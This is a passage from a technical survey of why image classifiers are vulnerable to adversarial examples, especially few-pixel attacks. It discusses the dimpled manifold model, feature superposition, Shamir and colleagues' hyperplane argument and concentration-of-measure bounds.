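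One of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's test cases has two classes, each a flat square of side 20, lying parallel at a distance of 2. The 450 training points form a grid, and every point on the squares is within 1 of a training point. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the balls therefore cover the squares completely, so a classifier that is right inside the balls is right on all the data. But the bound is about $3.5/d$, so the balls cover at most 29% of the tube when the codimension is 10, 3.5% when it is 100, and 0.7% when it is 500. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell adversarially trained networks on this data, they still found adversarial examples less than 1 away from the squares, and the distances shrank as the codimension rose.

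They also trained networks to separate two concentric circles in spaces of increasing dimension, and measured the share of adversarial changes that pointed within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. The last column below gives the same share for random directions, which follows from the geometry of a sphere.

| Codimension | Adversarial changes | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
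| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | about 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99% |

The attacks were clearly biased towards directions off the circle in low codimension. The last two rows are not evidence of such a bias in high codimension, because nearly every direction there leads off the circle.

The strongest objection comes from their own results. At every codimension they tried, a nearest neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, correctly labelled the points around the two squares. They also prove that ball-based training can need at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many training points as nearest neighbours for the same guarantee, a factor of 1,024 when $k$ is 20. High codimension leaves room for errors, but the learning method determines whether they occur. Tanay and Griffin found something similar when they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels across. The change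 needed to fool a linear classifier grew about sevenfold, in proportion to the length of the images, so it looked no fainter. However, they had added slight noise to every pixel, which gave the data some variation in all directions.

The volume theorem does not show whether changing a few pixels can change the label, because the slices containing those changes have no volume. A tube could be almost entirely correct and still contain a wrong region along one pixel's axis, or be almost entirely wrong and still be correct along that axis. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, distance is more informative. Changing one grey pixel moves an image by at most 1, so it can change the label only if the closest training image from a wrong class is at most 2 farther away than the closest one from the right class.

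Networks have no such protection. The update to each first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its pixel. If a pixel is black, with value 0, in every training digit, training therefore leaves its weights at their random starting values, unless a separate penalty shrinks them. Turning the pixel white then adds an arbitrary amount to the input of every first-layer unit. Whether that changes the label depends on the network, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell did not test it.

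### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) describe how training could pull the boundary towards the data. They picture the manifold of natural images as a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with cat and dog images scattered over it. They argue that the boundary becomes another nearly horizontal sheet, passing just below each cat and just above each dog, rather than the vertical wall winding between them that one might expect.

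The boundary starts training in a random position. Wherever it runs above or below the sheet, one class is on the wrong side, so training moves the boundary towards the sheet. Shamir and colleagues call this phase clinging. The boundary then forms shallow dimples that put individual images on their correct sides. If the margin changes steeply in the vertical direction, even a shallow dimple gives a confident prediction, so moving the boundary farther away would reduce the training loss very little.

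In a later version of the paper, Shamir and colleagues show both phases in a small network trained on points along a line in a square, and again on points in a plane inside a cube. They could not draw the boundary for CIFAR-10, so they measured its average distance from test images during training. The distance fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model, but it shows only that the boundary approached the images, not that it formed a dimpled sheet.

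Their main experiment on photographs compares attacks along the manifold with attacks perpendicular to it. To approximate the manifold, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. They treated the set of rebuilt images as flat around each test image. They then ran a gradient attack three times, once without restriction, once only along this flat surface, and once only perpendicular to it. The table gives the average L2 distances to an adversarial example.

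| Images | Along the manifold | Perpendicular to it | Along the manifold, relative to no restriction | Expected for a random subspace of the same dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 1.05 | 3.6 times | 7 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.87 | 0.305 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 0.849 | 0.152 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

Attacks perpendicular to the manifold needed changes only 1% to 3% longer than those of unrestricted attacks, while attacks along the manifold needed changes several times longer. The changes along the manifold also made visual sense, such as adding a loop to the top of a 7 to make it a 9.

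But the square-root law predicts a longer path for any attack confined to so few dimensions, as the last column shows. Along the manifold, the boundary was farther away than the law predicts on CIFAR-10, but closer on MNIST and ImageNet. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the nearest crossing lies mostly off the manifold, but gives little support to the stronger claim that training keeps the boundary away in the manifold's own directions.

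Experiments on artificial images give better support for the stronger claim. Shamir and colleagues used a formula to generate images of 3,072 values from lists of 128 numbers, which defined the manifold exactly. When the formula was nonlinear, the first step of an attack was 18 or 33 times as long as its component along the manifold, compared with about 4.9 times for a random direction. When the formula was linear, the ratio was 1, so the attack stayed on the manifold. Dimples would not have helped there, because a flat boundary could already separate the classes.

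Published criticism has focused on the broader assumption that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks confined to an approximate manifold succeeded more often than attacks that left it. It concludes that the assumption may not fully explain adversarial examples. Each study had to estimate the manifold, so the studies may disagree partly because they searched different surfaces.

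Another difficulty is that a dimple beneath an image should curve around it, but Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary near images in normally trained networks tends to curve away. However, averaging curvature over thousands of directions could hide dimples that bend only along the manifold's few dimensions. Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary curves more between an image and its adversarial version than between two test images, which fits the idea that the boundary bends most near the data.

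Shamir and others made a separate argument about few-pixel changes in 2019, based on hyperplanes, but the dimpled manifold experiments use L2 and L-infinity. Still, a one-pixel change mostly leaves the manifold. If unit vectors along the $n$ coordinate axes are projected onto a flat $k$-dimensional surface, the squared lengths of the projections add up to exactly $k$. With 128 dimensions out of 3,072, a change to one colour value is therefore on average about 96% off the surface, measured by squared length.

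A change can leave the manifold without moving far toward the boundary. Shamir and colleagues describe a typical adversarial change as resembling random noise, with entries of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ per unit of length. On CIFAR-10 that is 0.018, so changing one colour value by the full range of 1 would cover only 0.018 of the roughly 0.30 to a flat boundary. An attacker would have to change at least 17 colour values, or six pixels. Yet CornerSearch needed a median of only two pixels on another CIFAR-10 network. The dimpled manifold model can explain such small counts only with an additional assumption, such as pixels with unusually large effects or a margin that bends over the length of a full pixel change.

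### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the boundary lies close because networks learn patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. People ignore these patterns or never notice them. A network rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to do so. Shamir and colleagues describe the experiment behind this account:

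1. Train a network on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images.
2. Use it to alter every training image slightly so that it predicts a wrong label, following a fixed scheme. Birds become "cat", cats become "deer", and so on.
3. Train a second network from scratch on only the altered images, with those wrong labels.
4. Test the second network on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

The second network's training set contained pictures of birds labelled "cat" and cats labelled "deer", but no recognizable cat labelled "cat". The network still labelled a large share of the real cats correctly. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the slight alterations contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class, and that the second network learned to rely on them.

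This result is hard to explain by overfitting alone. If the boundary were close to natural images only because the first network had learned accidental quirks of its training images, a second network that learned those quirks should do no better than chance on new photographs.

The dimpled manifold model explains this result differently. The alterations move each cat just across the first network's boundary in one direction and each bird just across it in the other. The second network fits its boundary to these altered images, which puts it close to the first boundary, so the two networks label real photographs similarly. Shamir and colleagues regard the two explanations as compatible. Their main objection is that Ilyas and colleagues do not explain what makes one feature robust and another fragile.

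The experiment doesn't show whether few-pixel changes also contain predictive patterns. Its alterations were tiny, while a pixel forced to pure red or white may not resemble any pattern found in photographs. If the experiment were repeated with few-pixel alterations and the second network still recognized real cats, the altered pixels would have to contain predictive patterns too.

### Features that share directions

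More recent work looks for the source of the fragility inside the network. A layer with $m$ units can have at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but networks seem to represent more than $m$ features by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most images. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder can recover both almost perfectly, while a linear decoder always leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained.

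An attacker can activate combinations of features that rarely occur together. Suppose a network has to identify the largest of four inputs but has only two hidden units. It could store inputs 1 and 3 as steps to the right and left, and inputs 2 and 4 as steps up and down. The logits are then $x_1-x_3$, $x_2-x_4$, $x_3-x_1$ and $x_4-x_2$. For the inputs (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), the first logit is the highest at 0.6, so the network correctly outputs label 1. Raising the third input to 0.3 lowers that logit to 0.3, below the second at 0.4. The network now outputs label 2, although input 1 is still the largest and the only input that changed is unrelated to either label.

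Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on a general version of this task. The overlaps between features predicted the direction of successful L2 attacks with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When they gave the network as many hidden units as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. Networks with similar overlaps were also vulnerable to the same attacks. The success rate of attacks transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the training data forced their features into the same arrangement.

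Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, varied superposition in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, using sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of learned features. An iterative gradient attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks combine many small overlaps between features. The relabelled-data result is also consistent with this explanation, since the altered images would contain mixtures of features that the network uses.

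The evidence is weaker for image classifiers than for these small networks. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there. Stevinson and colleagues forced superposition in image classifiers by narrowing the last layer before the logits. When that layer had two units for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between classes correlated at 0.89 with the effects of attacks on the logits of classes that were neither the original label nor the target. With ten units, the correlation was 0.16. The narrowest networks were also much less accurate, at 59% compared with 89%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

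Both teams tested only attacks that limit the L2 or L-infinity size of a change. The four-input example shows that shared directions can also produce one-coordinate adversarial examples, but each input in that example is itself a feature. In a photograph, one pixel affects many features through several layers, and an extreme colour may activate them in ways that a faint change would not. An experiment could test the link by checking whether few-pixel attacks select the pixels that activate the most strongly overlapping features.

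## Reaching any chosen label: the hyperplane argument

None of the explanations in the previous section predicts how many pixels an attacker has to change to get one particular wrong label. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, derive such a number. They argue that in a ReLU network with $m$ labels, changing about $m$ coordinates is enough to take any input to any label. (The dimpled manifold model is separate work by Shamir and other co-authors.)

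The argument starts with flat surfaces, where much of it can be proved, and then extends to networks, where it depends on stronger assumptions. Throughout, each coordinate may take any real value.

### Cells and sign patterns

Suppose $m$ hyperplanes cut an $n$-dimensional space into cells. (In this section, $m$ without brackets is a number of hyperplanes or labels, not the margin.) Each hyperplane has a linear function that is positive on one side and negative on the other. Together, the $m$ functions are $Mx + b$, where $M$ is a matrix of weights with one row per hyperplane and one column per coordinate. The signs of the $m$ values identify the cell that contains $x$. Twenty hyperplanes can make $2^{20}$ cells, a little over a million, if the space has at least 20 dimensions.

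The classifier assigns labels to cells, and many cells can share a label, so a decision region can have almost any shape. Unlike the linear classifiers of earlier sections, this one does not compare scores.

Shamir and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if some combination of at most $k$ columns of $M$ has the target cell's sign pattern, then changing at most $k$ coordinates can move any starting point into that cell.

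To prove this, let $d$ be the direction that corresponds to the combination. It has at most $k$ non-zero entries, and $Md$ has the target's signs. Moving a distance $c$ along it gives

$$M(x + c\,d) + b = (Mx + b) + c\,Md$$

The first term on the right is fixed, while the second grows with $c$. Once $c$ is large enough, the second term determines every sign, and the point is in the target cell.

The following example has two hyperplanes and two pixels, A and B, which both start black.

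| | Hyperplane 1 | Hyperplane 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the original image | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Effect of raising A by 1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Effect of raising B by 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The image is in cell (+, −) and the target is (−, +). Column A has the target's sign pattern, so by the theorem, changing A alone is enough. But A has to rise above 2 to cross the second hyperplane, and the brightest valid value is 1. With valid values, the attacker has to change both pixels, for example by setting A to 1 and B to 0.5, which gives −0.1 for the first hyperplane and 0.15 for the second.

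The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it requires movement in the target's direction even for hyperplanes that the image doesn't need to cross. In some arrangements, no sparse change works. Shamir and colleagues describe one cell where every coordinate is below 1 and another where every coordinate is above 2, so moving from one to the other requires changing every coordinate. This arrangement needs $2n$ hyperplanes, and they are interested in what typically happens with far fewer.

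### How many coordinates a typical target takes

If the signs in $M$ are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a given column has the target's pattern with probability $1/2^m$. One coordinate is therefore likely to be enough once $n$ exceeds $2^m$, which is about a million for 20 hyperplanes.

Two coordinates can produce many more sign patterns than one, because their columns $g$ and $h$ can be mixed in any proportion. Each of the $m$ entries of a mixture $ug + vh$ is zero along one line through the origin of the $(u, v)$ plane. If these lines are all different, they cut the plane into $2m$ sectors, and crossing a line flips exactly one sign, so the mixtures produce exactly $2m$ sign patterns.

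The $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of columns together produce about $n^2 m$ patterns, counting repeats. This equals the number of possible patterns, $2^m$, when $n$ is about $\sqrt{2^m/m}$, which is 229 for 20 hyperplanes. Shamir and colleagues round this to 250 and conclude that changing two coordinates is typically enough to get from any of the roughly one million cells to any other.

Their simulation supports a weaker claim. In a random matrix with 250 columns, the pairs covered about 35% of the patterns, compared with about 70% if they were independent. At 250 coordinates, the theorem therefore guarantees a two-coordinate route to only about a third of the cells, although this share rises quickly towards 100% as $n$ grows.

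Pairs that share a column have many patterns in common, because every mixture that is mostly $g$ has the same pattern as $g$ or differs from it in only a few signs, whatever the other column is. The 31,125 pairs produce about 1.2 million patterns, counting repeats. About 30% of these are the patterns of single columns, their opposites, or patterns one sign away from either, even though such patterns make up only about 1% of all patterns.

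For $k$ columns, the number of patterns is $2\sum_{d=0}^{k-1}\binom{m-1}{d}$, which Shamir and colleagues approximate as $m^{k-1}$. Assuming independence again, they estimate that $k$ coordinates are enough when

$$n > \frac{2^{m/k}}{m^{(k-1)/k}}$$

The approximation drops some constant factors. For 20 hyperplanes, the next table compares it with the value of $n$ at which the exact number of patterns, counting repeats, reaches $2^{20}$.

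| Coordinates changed | Patterns per choice of columns | $n$ by the formula | $n$ by exact counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 40 | 229 | 230 |
| 3 | 382 | 14 | 27 |

Theorem 1 and the pattern counts are proved, but the values of $n$ are heuristic. Shamir and colleagues say they could not prove the two-coordinate estimate, because the pairs are correlated. The random signs are also an assumption. In a classifier trained on photographs, neighbouring pixels may well have similar weights, and columns with nearly the same pattern add little to the coverage.

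### Following a path through a ReLU network

A ReLU network is not a set of hyperplanes, but it is piecewise linear. Image space divides into many pieces, and within each piece the logits are linear functions of the pixel values. Where a ReLU unit switches on or off, one piece ends and another begins. Shamir and colleagues use this to construct a targeted example for a network with $m$ labels:

1. Take the original image $x$ and any image $y$ that already has the target label. They may differ in every pixel.
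2. Draw a straight line from $x$ to $y$ and record the logits along it. They trace a path of straight segments from the logits of $x$ to those of $y$.
3. Choose any $m$ coordinates of $x$ and freeze all the others.
4. Within the current linear piece, an $m \times m$ matrix describes how the chosen coordinates affect the $m$ logits. If the matrix is invertible, exactly one change to the coordinates moves the logits along the recorded path. Make that change until the path bends or a ReLU unit switches.
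5. Calculate the new matrix and continue until the logits equal those of $y$.

The final image has the same logits as $y$ but differs from $x$ in at most $m$ coordinates. The procedure may take thousands of steps, but it always adjusts the same coordinates, so the L0 size of the total change never exceeds $m$. Shamir and colleagues point out that this argument would fail for L2, where many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

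The path can be blocked in several ways, one of which is that the matrix in step 4 might not be invertible. Shamir and colleagues argue that this has probability zero, because a random matrix of real numbers is almost never singular and a network has only finitely many pieces. But each matrix in a network is a product of the layers' weight matrices with inactive units removed, so it is singular whenever fewer than $m$ units are active in some layer, whatever the weights are.

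Another obstacle, which they call reflection, occurs when a ReLU unit switches and the new matrix sends the coordinates back across the boundary they just reached. Take a network with one output, $|a|$, which two ReLU units can compute as $\max(0,a) + \max(0,-a)$. If the path requires the output to fall from 1 to −1, the procedure lowers $a$ from 1 to 0. Below 0 the slope reverses, so lowering the output means raising $a$, and the procedure gets stuck at 0. *Detecting invariant expanding cones for generating word sets to identify chaos* (2020), a paper on dynamical systems, gives the general rule for two linear pieces that meet at a flat boundary. If their determinants have opposite signs, the map folds space along the boundary and sends both sides to the same side of the fold.

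Changing $m + 1$ coordinates avoids reflection. The extra coordinate allows a whole line of changes, instead of a single one, to produce the required logits in the new piece. Unless this line is parallel to the boundary, part of it lies on the far side, and the procedure can move toward a point there. For example, if the output is $|a| + b/2$, changing $a$ from 0 to −1 and lowering $b$ by 4 reduces the output by 1.

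### The failure that remains possible

The procedure can also take infinitely many ever-smaller steps and converge to a point partway along the path. Shamir and colleagues call this a sinkhole. They suggest that choosing randomly among the available directions may avoid it, but list a proof as an open problem.

A small example shows that such a proof cannot exist for every network and every choice of coordinates. Suppose a two-label network has the margin $|a| + |b| + c$, and all three coordinates start at 1. Lowering $c$ far enough makes the margin negative, but an attacker who changes only $a$ and $b$ can never get it below 1. The network has a single output, so $m = 1$ and the $m + 1$ procedure should succeed with two coordinates. Instead, it circles towards $a = b = 0$ in ever smaller steps. This sinkhole occurs because the slice contains no adversarial example, not because the procedure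 is faulty.

Radons (2017), in *A note on surjectivity of piecewise affine mappings*, gives a condition that would rule this out. The paper proves that a piecewise linear map from $m$ coordinates to $m$ outputs reaches every possible output if the determinants of all its unbounded pieces are non-zero and have the same sign. If the map from $m$ coordinates to the logits meets this condition, those coordinates could produce any logits. Shamir and colleagues assume only that the matrices are invertible, which allows determinants of both signs, as in $|a|$.

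### Turning a 7 into any other digit

Shamir and colleagues tested the procedure on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, which classified 95.72% of test digits correctly. They chose the 11 pixels whose brightness varied most across the training images. Starting from a 7, they ran 1,000 randomised attempts to follow the path, abandoning any that strayed from it or exceeded 2,000 steps.

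Many attempts failed, but some followed the whole path. By changing the same 11 pixels in different ways, Shamir and colleagues made the network classify the 7 as each of the other nine digits. In the example they give in full, all ten logits of the altered 7 match those of a real 3 to two decimal places. Its logit for "3" rises from 2.37 to 18.69, and its logit for "7" falls from 11.98 to 4.52.

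The procedure found no adversarial examples when changing 10 pixels, which fits the prediction that reflection blocks the path unless there is an extra coordinate. But the procedure searches only for images that reproduce a chosen list of logits, so its failure does not show that changing 10 pixels cannot produce the target label. The experiment also covers only a small network and easy images, and the procedure does not keep pixel values between 0 and 1.

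### Pixel values outside the valid range

The argument puts no limits on pixel values, which is the most serious objection to applying it to images. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not carry over directly to images, whose pixel values are limited. They suggest changing more coordinates by smaller amounts, but do not establish how many more would be needed.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020), a direct reply, shows how large the values can become. Suppose the inputs have $d$ coordinates between −1 and 1, and a linear classifier's weights are all at most $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. If the classifier's output is at least 1, reversing its sign by changing a fixed number of coordinates requires changing at least one of them by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. For a digit with 784 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is 28. An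 attacker who changes 11 pixels has to move at least one of them by 28/11, or about 2.5, which is more than the valid range's width of 2.

Large values can also arise because two pixels have similar effects. Suppose an attacker wants to lower one logit by 2 and raise another by 1. Raising pixel A by 1 changes the two logits by −1 and 0.2, and raising pixel B by 1 changes them by −0.9 and 0.3. The only solution is to lower A by 2.5 and raise B by 5. The changes have to be this large because they cancel much of each other's effect, so the attacker must rely on the small difference between the two pixels' effects. Inverting a matrix for 11 pixels can involve the same cancellation.

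Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, note that a classifier can always force pixel values into the range from 0 to 1 before using them. ReLU units can do this, since $\max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1)$ equals $x$ within the range and stays at 0 or 1 outside it. The clipped network is still a ReLU network with the same number of labels. If the $m + 1$ argument held for every ReLU network, it would hold for this one too, and clipping the resulting pixel values would give a valid image.

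But some clipped networks are counterexamples. An earlier section described a two-label linear classifier with 784 equal weights of 1/28, for which an attacker had to change 23 pixels of a mid-grey image. With clipping added, changing three pixels cannot change the image's label, however extreme their values. The argument fails because once a pixel is clipped, changing it further does not affect the logits, which makes the matrix singular.

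A slight change to the clipping would restore invertibility, with the output falling by 0.001 for each unit of input above 1 instead of staying constant. A single pixel could then change the label, but only with a value of about 11,700. Assuming that the network is in general position, with no exact coincidences among its weights, therefore removes the mathematical obstacle, but the resulting image is still far from valid.

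*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a ReLU network becomes linear far enough along almost any ray from the origin and that, under a mild condition, the probability it assigns to one label approaches 100%. The prediction there depends on how fast each logit grows, not on any resemblance to an image. The paper also notes that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because image space is bounded.

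### Does the number of labels determine the pixel count?

The argument gives a number close to $m$ because the procedure matches all $m$ logits. A targeted attack needs much less, since the target's logit only has to exceed the others. If changing one pixel raises the target's logit without changing the others, that pixel may be enough, whether there are ten labels or a thousand. So $m + 1$ is at best an upper estimate of how many coordinates an attacker needs to change.

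The next table compares the estimate with Carlini and Wagner's averages for random target labels, all from valid images.

| Images | $m + 1$ coordinates | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 | 16 pixels (16 coordinates) |
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 13 pixels (up to 39 coordinates) |
| ImageNet | 1,001 | 410 pixels (up to 1,230 coordinates) |

Later attacks needed far fewer coordinates than predicted, although the ImageNet figures look close. Croce and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 500 ImageNet images, each with a random target label, and allowed changes to only 150 coordinates. The best gradient attack reached the target for 92.8% of the images on one network and 94.2% on another, and their own random search reached it for 90.8% and 80.0%. So for most of these images, changing less than a sixth of the predicted number of coordinates was enough, even with valid pixel values.

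By contrast, Pal and colleagues built Box-NN, a ten-label classifier that resists changes to more than 11 pixels. It stores labelled boxes, each giving an allowed range for every pixel. It counts how many of an image's pixels fall outside each box's ranges and chooses the label of the box with the lowest count. Changing one pixel alters each count by at most 1, however extreme the new value. If the lowest count is more than $2k$ below the count of every box with a different label, changing $k$ pixels cannot alter the prediction.

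On MNIST, this proves that for at least half of the test digits, the prediction is correct and stays correct under any change to 13 pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the number is 22. Box-NN therefore shows that having ten labels does not in itself make a classifier vulnerable to changes in 11 pixels. This does not contradict the argument of Shamir and colleagues, because Box-NN's counts jump when a pixel leaves a range, so it is not a piecewise linear network of the kind they studied.

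### Later theorems on random networks

Most of the theory that followed measured changes in L2 instead of L0. Daniely and Schacham, who say the work of Shamir and colleagues inspired theirs, studied networks with random weights, a single output and layers that shrink rapidly. They proved that for most such networks and most inputs $x$, a change of length about $\lVert x \rVert/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output. Following the gradient in small enough steps finds this change. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, so it doesn't depend on how natural images are arranged.

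*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, by Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, removes the requirement that the layers shrink. It shows that near a typical input, such a network behaves almost like a random linear function. The network's gradient is large compared with its output and hardly changes over the short distance to the boundary. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers. The paper also proves that some limit on depth is necessary, because sufficiently deep random networks can be almost constant, which leaves no adversarial examples near the input.

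These theorems do not imply that changing a few pixels is enough. The gradient of a random network is spread over all the coordinates, much like the even weights in Daniely and Schacham's linear example. If the network stayed nearly linear over full pixel changes, the number of valid changes needed would grow roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, and would not depend on the number of labels.

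Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) come closer to the few-pixel case in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, where they calculated how steep such networks can be when the input change is measured in any $L_p$ norm. For L1, this steepness is the fastest rate at which the output can respond to any single coordinate, anywhere in the input space. In wide networks without offsets, they found this rate to be proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, apart from a factor that grows very slowly with depth. This is about as steep as the response to the best combination of all coordinates.

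So at some inputs, changing one coordinate has a very large effect. But Dirksen and colleagues found that the gradient at one fixed input is not enough to establish this rate for L1, although it nearly is for L2 and L-infinity. The inputs where single coordinates have the steepest effect are therefore exceptional, and the theorem does not show that any given image is near one. All three papers concern untrained networks with one output, so they do not address the claim that an attacker can choose among many labels.

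### What the argument predicts about adversarial training

Shamir and colleagues conclude that adversarial training should not affect whether few-coordinate adversarial examples exist. Adversarial training changes the weights, but the network remains piecewise linear and has the same number of labels, and their argument relies on little else. They apply the same reasoning to defences that add layers to a network. In *A Simple Explanation for the Mysterious Existence of Adversarial Examples*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, Shamir also describes many proposed defences as unlikely to succeed.

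They suggest that adding random noise to the input might work as a defence, because it makes the starting point of the path uncertain. Filtering the image might also work, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which they say breaks the continuity that the procedure relies on. However, a median is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the pixel values. A better reason to expect a median filter to help is that a single extreme pixel barely changes the median, so the attacker gains little by using large values.

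Without limits on pixel values, the prediction is hard to test and has little bearing on images. Adversarial training might move all the few-coordinate adversarial examples outside the valid range without eliminating any. The prediction would then hold in the unbounded space, even though no valid image with that many changes or fewer would fool the network.

Results from networks trained against few-pixel changes are consistent with this possibility. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that the random search of Croce and colleagues found no adversarial example for 35% to 61% of the images tested on such networks. The search tried only valid colours, so these results do not refute the argument of Shamir and colleagues, which allows a pixel to be thousands of times brighter than white.

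## What volume arguments guarantee

Volume arguments consider only points inside the box, so they don't rely on impossible pixel values. They show that in a space with thousands of dimensions, any region of moderate volume can be reached from almost every valid image by changing relatively few pixel values. This holds for every classifier, trained or untrained, because the proofs use only the share of the box that each label fills.

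### Why almost every point is near a large region

A classifier might label images of 784 black or white pixels "dark" if fewer than half the pixels are white and "light" otherwise. If a fair coin toss sets each pixel, the number of white pixels averages 392, with a standard deviation of 14. About 98% of these images have between 359 and 425 white pixels, so flipping at most 34 pixels can change their label. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so with 100 times as many pixels, an attacker would need to flip about ten times as many, which is a tenth as large a fraction of the image.

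Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, proved a version for regions of any shape. Let $B$ be a set of images, such as all those that a classifier labels wrongly, and let $\text{dist}(x,B)$ be the smallest number of coordinates one has to change to move $x$ into $B$. In the form that Pal and colleagues use, a uniformly random point $x$ of the box satisfies

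$$P\big(\text{dist}(x,B) \geq t\big) \leq \frac{e^{-t^2/n}}{\text{vol}(B)}$$

where $n$ is the number of coordinates and $\text{vol}(B)$ is the share of the box that $B$ fills.

The proof adds one coordinate at a time. A point can reach $B$ either by keeping the new coordinate's value and moving to a point of $B$ that shares it, or by changing that value, which counts as one change, and moving to any point of $B$. Using whichever option gives the better bound, Talagrand shows that for every $s > 0$ the average of $e^{s\,\text{dist}(x,B)}$ is at most $e^{ns^2/4}/\text{vol}(B)$. If a share $p$ of the points are at least $t$ changes away from $B$, this average is at least $p\,e^{st}$. So $p$ is at most $e^{ns^2/4 - st}/\text{vol}(B)$, and setting $s = 2t/n$ gives the inequality.

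For a CIFAR-10-sized image, $n$ is 3,072. If the wrong regions fill half the box and $t$ is 128, the right-hand side is just under 0.01. Changing about 128 coordinates is therefore enough to move 99% of random points into a wrong region.

The proof also works if each unit is a whole colour pixel instead of a single number. Then $n$ is the number of pixels, which gives the following figures for a wrong region that fills half the box.

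| Image | Pixels | Pixel changes that bring 99% of random points within reach | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 65 | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 74 | 7.2% |
| ImageNet crop | 50,176 | 516 | 1.0% |

Attacks on real networks often need to change far fewer pixels. CornerSearch, for example, needs a median of two on CIFAR-10. The inequality can't explain such small numbers because it applies to every classifier, including some that are much harder to fool than trained networks.

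A better proof would not close the gap. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) consider a classifier that adds up all the colour values and checks whether the total exceeds half the maximum. For random CIFAR-10-sized images, the total has a standard deviation of 16, and about half the images are more than 10 away from the threshold. Changing one colour value shifts the total by at most 1, so at least 11 values must change to alter the class of any of these images. The standard deviation grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so a guarantee that covers all classifiers has to grow at that rate too.

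### Regions that fill little of the box

In these examples, Talagrand's inequality allows up to 1% of the box to be out of reach, so a label with a smaller region could lie entirely within that part. Dai and Gifford rule this out for images with a finite number of brightness levels. They prove that if a region contains at most half of all possible images, all but a fraction $2e^{-2c^2}$ of its images can be moved out of it by changing $2 + c\sqrt{n}$ coordinates. At CIFAR-10 size, more than 99% of the images in any such region can be moved out by changing 92 coordinates, or by changing 54 pixels.

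The theorem also applies to a person who sorts images and leaves meaningless static unlabelled. If the person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled, nearly every image they would label is within 54 pixels of one they would label differently or not at all. Photographs can be exceptions because they are a minute part of what a person can recognize. Dai and Gifford give the example of a parachute drawn in thin lines over random static, where erasing a few lines removes the parachute.

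Because the theorem counts every possible image equally, clear photographs could all belong to the exceptional 1%.

### The sparse theorem and its density constant

An argument about photographs has to account for some images being more likely than others. Shafahi and colleagues describe each class by a probability density over the box and write $U_c$ for the maximum density of class $c$. A class spread evenly over the box has $U_c = 1$, and any other class has a higher value.

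Their theorem on sparse changes assumes that the classifier's region for label $c$ fills at most half the box. (Pal and colleagues restate this as a condition on how common the class is, but the proof needs the volume.) A random image from class $c$ then has a probability of at least

$$1 - 2U_c\, e^{-t^2/n}$$

of being either misclassified already or within $t$ changed coordinates of a wrong label.

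In the proof, a point is safe if it is more than $t$ changes from any wrong label. The wrong regions fill at least half the box, so by Talagrand's inequality the safe points have a volume of at most $2e^{-t^2/n}$. The probability that an image of the class is safe is at most this volume multiplied by $U_c$, which gives $2U_c e^{-t^2/n}$.

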